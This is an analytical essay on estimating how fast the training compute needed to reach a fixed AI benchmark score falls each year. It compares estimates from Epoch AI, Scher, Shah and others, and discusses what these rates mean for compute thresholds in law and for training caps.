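Shah thinks the analysis overstates progress because later models are more likely to have had reasoning training and more exposure to the benchmarks. Scher responds that reasoning is an algorithmic improvement like any other, and that nobody would have objected to later models using transformers. Shah replies that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of getting a result, but reasoning models shift some of that cost from training to use. Scher argues that running a model on a dangerous task usually costs little compared with the budgets of many bad actors. Shah would rather measure the tasks people now pay for, where the running cost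 does matter.

Shah and Scher also disagreed about how much weight to put on such scattered results. On the Confident data alone, a method that can't give a factor below 1 produced 1.15 at one level and 19,400 at another. Shah took this as a sign that the method is unreliable, while Scher concluded only that nobody should trust the exact figure. Taking other evidence into account, Scher estimates a factor of 20 for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

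Shah also suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with Grok or Llama and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a single figure describes neither case well. This would be hard to do, since the compute figures for most GPT, Claude and Gemini models are guesses or missing.

### Direct estimates on Epoch AI's scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried nearly the same analysis a little earlier, on a capability scale where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart. The ten score bands from which they estimated a slope contained only 6 to 12 models each.

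They also turned the question round and asked how far capability rose at a fixed amount of compute. For each of 19 compute levels they gathered the models within a factor of √2 on either side and fitted a line through the ones that set new highs in capability. The rises ran from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. Their average slope of 0.168 units for each unit of the logarithm of compute turns this into

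e^(0.4 / 0.168) = 11 times less compute a year

This is close to the median of 10 from the bands, although the conversion borrows its slope from their main method.

The main method uses the slope to separate the effect of compute from the quality of the algorithms, then measures how fast that quality rises. The paper includes several variants of this method.

| Method | Times less compute a year | Range |
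|---|---|---|
| Slope from Llama families, most capable models (main estimate) | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Slope from Llama families, models with the best algorithms | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Slope from all models, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Slope from all models, models with the best algorithms | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| One regression on compute and date together | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Direct lines through records | 10 | 2 to 400 |

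The rows that use a slope fitted to all models have the narrowest ranges, but they are known to underestimate progress. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope for compute includes some of the gain from better methods. The effects of compute and methods are also hard to separate in the single regression.

Ho, Denain and colleagues have slightly more confidence in the main estimate of 6 than in the direct lines, partly because variants of the main estimate roughly agree with one another. The direct lines also have very little data behind them, because a fair comparison requires restrictions such as a narrow band and a leading model at the start.

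Scher found this unconvincing. The main estimate depends on a slope from only 12 models in three Llama families, fewer than the direct method uses, and the three families alone give central rates from 4 to 20. Shah answered that the small dataset mattered less than how widely the direct results vary and how strongly they respond to choices that shouldn't matter. Scher's objection is fair, but it mostly shows that the figure of 6 is also unreliable, and it doesn't make the direct results more reliable.

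Scher also argued at first that the Epoch index was noisy because many of its scores rested on only two benchmarks. He had looked at only one of two data tables, and he withdrew the point when someone from Epoch AI told him the minimum was four benchmarks. He still prefers the Artificial Analysis index because an average of test scores is easier to interpret than a fitted capability estimate.

The median of 10 and Scher's median of 16 are probably as close as one could expect from two such analyses. The analyses use different scales and different rules for which models count, but both take their compute figures from Epoch AI, so errors in those figures would affect both.

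### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Anson Ho made a much simpler comparison in Epoch AI's newsletter. GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about the same compute to train, but the newer model does much better on MMLU. Ho looked at how MMLU scores rose with pretraining compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models, and estimated that the improvement was equivalent to a 2- to 5-fold increase in compute each year.

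The claim of equal compute is easy to check. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which the 6ND rule turns into 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for each token. Its training took roughly 210,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, whose 16-bit peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation that makes

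210,000 × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 = 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP

The two models are five years and two months apart, so a gain of 2 to 5 times a year compounds to a total of between 36-fold and 4,100-fold. This long span is the main strength of the comparison, because a threefold error in either compute figure changes the yearly factor by a factor of only about 1.2.

The estimate is weak in its conversion from score to compute. The later GPT models had better methods than GPT-3 as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute and the estimated rate of progress is too low. Developers have also had years to train for MMLU, which appeared in 2020, and this pushes the estimate up. MMLU has a ceiling, which magnifies the effect of any error in the score.

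### The forecasts for September 2026

New measurements from 2026 are scarce. Epoch AI's list of its work on software progress runs to September 2026, and its most recent estimate of the rate is Ho's guess from February of about 10 times per year. Short of new measurements, the best option would be to test the old estimates, which is possible because Scher and Shah both wrote down forecasts.

They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 when it came out on 29 September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each predicted the least compute that any model would have used to reach 65 by a year later.

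| Forecaster | Compute for a score of 65 (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Fall in a year | Interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13-fold | 4 to 63 |

Scher had offered to bet, but Shah replied that settling a bet takes time and that the stakes would have to reach six or seven figures to be worth his. He offered his forecast as a substitute. It relies on Scher's data, and Shah warned that the quantity it predicts overstates what he would call catch-up progress. Scher was surprised by how close the two central figures are. A 3-fold fall, which matches the older perplexity rate, would give 1.3 × 10²⁴, outside Shah's interval but inside Scher's.

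The date has passed, and nobody appears to have published a result. The forecasts are hard to check because Artificial Analysis replaced version 3.0 of its index within weeks of them, and the later versions are harder. If the forecasts are read literally, as referring to whichever version was current on the date, they can't be resolved, because no model scored 65 on that version.

Comparisons with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score of 65.9 only make sense on version 3.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so someone would have to run that version's ten tests on the small models of 2026. This wouldn't cost much, at least for models that anyone can download. Artificial Analysis put the cost of running its tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B at $151 at Alibaba's prices.

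Another option is to test DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on a current version and look for the model that matches its score with the least compute. But Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives half the weight in version 5.0.1 to knowledge work and coding, much of it in long tasks with tools. A small model trained for such tasks might outscore DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp there but score lower than it on the old tests.

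The forecasts are harder to meet than they look. With the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model with 1.8 billion active parameters, and 3 × 10²³ FLOP is enough for 2.8 billion. Shah's central figure is roughly the compute used to train GPT-3.

The programmer Simon Willison noted on 17 August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index, one point behind the latest DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters. Qwen 3.8 27B is very likely better than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which is a generation older than V4 Pro. But if all 27 billion of its parameters are active and Alibaba again used 18 trillion tokens, its training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took only 1.3 times as much. To meet Scher's central forecast, the Qwen model would have had to train on about 1.2 trillion tokens, which is implausibly few. A mixture-of-experts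 model with 2 or 3 billion active parameters is more likely to meet the forecast.

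## What the measured decline shows and what it can be used for

A fall in fixed-score compute shows how quickly other developers can match a score already reached. Better algorithms can also raise the best achievable score, which this method doesn't measure. For example, if a student model matches its teacher with a thirtieth of the compute, matching that score has become much easier, but the best score any model has reached hasn't changed.

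### The gain before the first record

The measurement leaves out the efficiency gains that made AlexNet possible, and Hernandez and Brown think these were larger than the gains they measured. No earlier system had matched AlexNet's accuracy, and scaling one up to do so would presumably have taken far more compute than AlexNet used. They give the example of DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. Scaling it up to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute.

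If the comparison goes back as far as brute-force search, the gain becomes extremely large and no longer means much. For such cases, they recommend looking at the whole curve of score against compute instead of a single ratio.

The argument that the measured decline misses some of the gain is convincing, but the suggested size of the missing gain, 100-fold or more for new capabilities, is a guess that has not been measured. Someone who only wants to know how soon others will match a known result can ignore the missing gain, because the first model already exists.

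### Testing the 7.5-million-fold estimate

Hernandez and Brown combined their result with the growth in training runs to estimate effective compute. The largest runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and ShuffleNet v2 had cut the compute for AlexNet's accuracy 25-fold by 2018:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates that a developer who scaled up 2012 methods, with more data, more parameters and some tuning but no new ideas, would have needed 25 times as much compute to match the best systems of 2018. The paper describes this estimate as more speculative than its other results.

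The product contains 18.2 doublings from compute and 4.6 from algorithms, so algorithms supply a fifth of the total. That share depends heavily on the 25:

| Assumption | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet stops at epoch 62 | 17 | 5.2 million |
| Published estimate | 25 | 7.5 million |
| Add 100-fold for new capabilities | 2,500 | 750 million |

The two factors also describe different things. The factor of 25 comes from training runs no larger than AlexNet's that labelled photographs as well as AlexNet did. The largest runs for any task, which by 2018 included training programs to play Go through self-play, give the factor of 300,000. AlexNet's training method could not have produced such a program with any amount of compute. Even on a single task, an old method can stop improving before it reaches the new score, and then the efficiency gain has no finite value.

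Estimates of effective compute can also count one improvement twice. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives the example of a company whose chips run at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, utilisation drops to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. If the company calls this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiplies it by the growth in its chips' combined peak speed, its estimate of the growth in effective compute is 1.5 times too high, because utilisation has only returned to its original level.

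### Gains that grow with scale

The product also assumes that a gain measured on small runs holds for large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training Transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that the Transformer replaced, at a range of small sizes on the same web text. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which took the Transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP. It needed 26 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4, which took the Transformer about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

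They fitted each network's results with the formula

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

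Most of the other changes they tested, such as newer activation functions and learning-rate schedules, gave small gains that didn't grow with scale. Four of them would have given a 3.4-fold gain if their separate effects had multiplied, but together they gave only a 1.33-fold gain.

The other large gain that depends on scale came from changing how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. Advice from 2020 favoured bigger models, but DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022 showed that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. By the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix, this correction gives a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7-fold at 10²³. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2025, they estimated a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 91% of that gain came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

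The Transformer's gain in a fixed-score measurement would be 6-fold with a target loss of 5.3 and 26-fold with a target of 4.4, and neither figure would change however large later runs became. So a gain measured at a modest score can be right for small developers and far too low for the largest runs. If the 25-fold gain on ImageNet had grown with scale as the Transformer's advantage does, it would be about 3,300-fold on runs 300,000 times larger, and the product of the gain and the increase in run size would be a billion instead of 7.5 million. Nobody has shown that image networks behave this way, and the rate of improvement at ResNet-50's accuracy was close to the rate at AlexNet's.

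Scale dependence can also make progress appear where there is none. Suppose developers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and then only make it bigger. If its advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, an analyst who compares each year's largest model with an LSTM will find algorithms improving by about 39% a year, although the algorithm has not changed. This example comes from Byrnes, who gives the rate as 50%. Gundlach and colleagues find growth of about 63% a year when they compare a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models with LSTMs, and no growth when they compare the same models with dense Transformers.

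Holding the score fixed avoids this illusion because the comparison is always made at the same point on the curve. The main perplexity estimate is more susceptible to it because Ho and colleagues fitted the same exponents to LSTMs and Transformers of every size.

### What the extrapolation is worth

The figure of over 20,000 comes from extending the curves far past the data. Epoch AI describes the step as five orders of magnitude, and for the LSTM, whose runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, it is six. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents become large errors in the total. For 2023-sized runs, Gundlach and colleagues first gave a total of 6,930-fold, and a revised appendix gives 3,360-fold. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives a range of 485 to 35,860 for the revised figure if the curves must still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP,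 and 17 to 2.16 million if they need not.

The LSTM may also have had worse settings. Removing dropout, a standard setting, lowered its loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in one test, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that thorough tuning at every size might improve its scaling. The earlier evidence they cite on the exponents is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found that Transformers scaled better than LSTMs on speech, while Bansal and colleagues found little difference between Transformers and a Transformer–LSTM hybrid.

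The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least up to about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The total gain at 10²³ FLOP could be a factor of hundreds or tens of thousands. The first estimate for 2023 was within a factor of about 3 of the 22,000-fold gain in the perplexity study, but with errors this large, the agreement could easily be luck.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every network on the same text and measured the loss on that text, so their experiments can't show any gain from better text. Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of the gain comes from better data. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data, because Qwen3 trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics,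 code and multiple-choice questions close to what the benchmarks test.

Millidge proposed checking this by training old and new architectures on both old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) ran essentially this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models from scratch on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

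| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Training recipe only | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

The last total is the yearly rate compounded over six years. If the two separate gains multiplied, the total would be 44-fold, so they overlap heavily when measured in compute. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, but they base this on test scores, where adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation.

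At a gain of 1.57-fold a year, the compute needed halves about every 18 months, which is much slower than most estimates for language models. Patel and Han expect their small runs to miss gains that appear only at scale, and they didn't test synthetic data or text from paid experts. The relative contributions of data and architecture may also shift as models grow. Their small models benefit from careful filtering because they can absorb so little, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. If so, a measurement at a modest score overstates how much data contributes at the frontier and understates how much architecture does.

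The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Gains in loss on a fixed text can only come from better architecture and better scaling, while gains in benchmark scores can also come from better training text. One of Gundlach's co-authors made a similar point online, after someone who shared Millidge's argument misread Gundlach's paper as support for it. The co-author replied that the paper measures gains in loss, not in performance on later tasks, and doesn't claim that data explains whatever its total leaves unexplained.

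### Sorting the gains by kind

Byrnes divides progress in language models into five categories. He says he is far from an expert and wrote quickly, so his figures are rough. The last column applies his categories to fixed-score compute.

| Kind | Examples | Byrnes's estimate | Does it lower fixed-score compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimiser, mixture of experts | The Transformer, then under 10-fold since 2018 | Yes |
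| Longer context | Attention that needs less memory | None | Mainly on tests with long inputs |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster code, lower precision | Perhaps 3- to 20-fold for a given setup, with a ceiling | No |
| Data | Expert-written text, synthetic text, distillation | None overall | Yes |
| New abilities | Reasoning, human feedback, images | Not measurable as efficiency | Only if the test rewards them |

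As a check, he uses nanochat, a small training program by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes suggests how the saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (optimisation) × 8 (data) = 600

Only the factors of 5 and 8 would reduce the FLOP count. Together they give a 40-fold reduction, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is also the ImageNet rate. But he chose the four factors to fit the total, so the match shows only that his account is possible.

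His estimate for the core algorithm is about 30% a year, which is too small to explain a fall of 16-fold or more a year on capability indices. If both figures are right, nearly all of the faster decline comes from data, distillation, reasoning and measurement errors. Some of these gains are harder to copy than a published architecture. A company that pays experts to write training material can keep it private, although rivals may recover part of its value by training on answers from the company's model.

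### From 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP

The measured rate is most useful for estimating how long a capability stays out of reach of developers with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor f each year, a K-fold fall takes

12 × ln K / ln f months

Suppose a developer first reaches some capability with 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Yearly factor | Until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Until 10²³ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
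| 3 | 25 months | 50 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP keeps 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for about a month, and 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 1,000 chips for the same time. A company with a tenth of the chips can therefore catch up once the compute needed falls tenfold, which takes between half a year and two years. Scher's own range for the fall in the coming year, 2- to 200-fold, gives a delay of 5 to 40 months.

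The best-supported trend line in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's analysis starts with GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and falls 8.6-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach the target score drops below 10²⁵ FLOP after about 4 months and below 10²⁴ FLOP after about 17 months.

The 10²³ column is less reliable than the 10²⁴ column because it assumes that the rate holds for longer, and a first model that used more compute than it needed speeds up only the first tenfold fall. The benchmark may also not track the capability that worries a government. If developers train small models specifically for the tests, those models will match the score before they match the ability.

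The marginal-cost rule fits this question because a follower can use any teacher models and data that already exist. If the original developer keeps its model private and limits access to its answers, the from-scratch rule fits better, and the delay is probably longer.

### Thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the size of the main training run as a proxy for risk and lists algorithmic progress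 among the main difficulties in verifying limits on training.

If a threshold stays fixed, the models just below it become more capable every year. To keep a 10²⁵ threshold at the same level of capability, a legislator would have to lower it after one year to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the 3-fold rate, 6.3 × 10²³ at the 16-fold rate, or 1.7 × 10²³ at the 60-fold rate. The highest and lowest of these values differ by a factor of 20, so the measurements can't support an automatic schedule for lowering the threshold. The EU law leaves some room for judgement, because the European Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk.

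The effect of a legal compute threshold depends as much on which compute the law counts as on the number itself. If the law counts only the additional compute used to produce a distilled student, the student can fall far below the threshold while matching a teacher above it. The preamble to the EU law includes compute for generating synthetic data but doesn't mention compute for training the model that generates it. Generating the examples for the students of DeepSeek's R1 took a tiny fraction of the compute used to train R1, so counting only that compute would hardly change a student's total. A law meant to cover such students needs to count something closer to all the compute behind them, including the teacher's training.

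Unlike a regulatory threshold, a cap on training forbids runs above a certain size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a proposed international cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The cap's designers assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, so they also want to restrict research on algorithms. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, a cap would hold for longer and the research restrictions would be less necessary. Gundlach and colleagues' total gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold, but it shrinks to 155-fold if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the time for the compute needed to halve rises from about 7 months to 13.

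Those figures cover only pretraining loss, and most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer. Better data and distillation can help small models a great deal, and the rates of 16- to 60-fold include both. Under a worldwide cap, developers could therefore keep reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities by using teacher models trained before the cap. They couldn't train larger teachers, so going beyond those capabilities would depend on how far improvements in algorithms and data can raise the best score at 10²⁴ FLOP. Fixed-score compute doesn't measure this.
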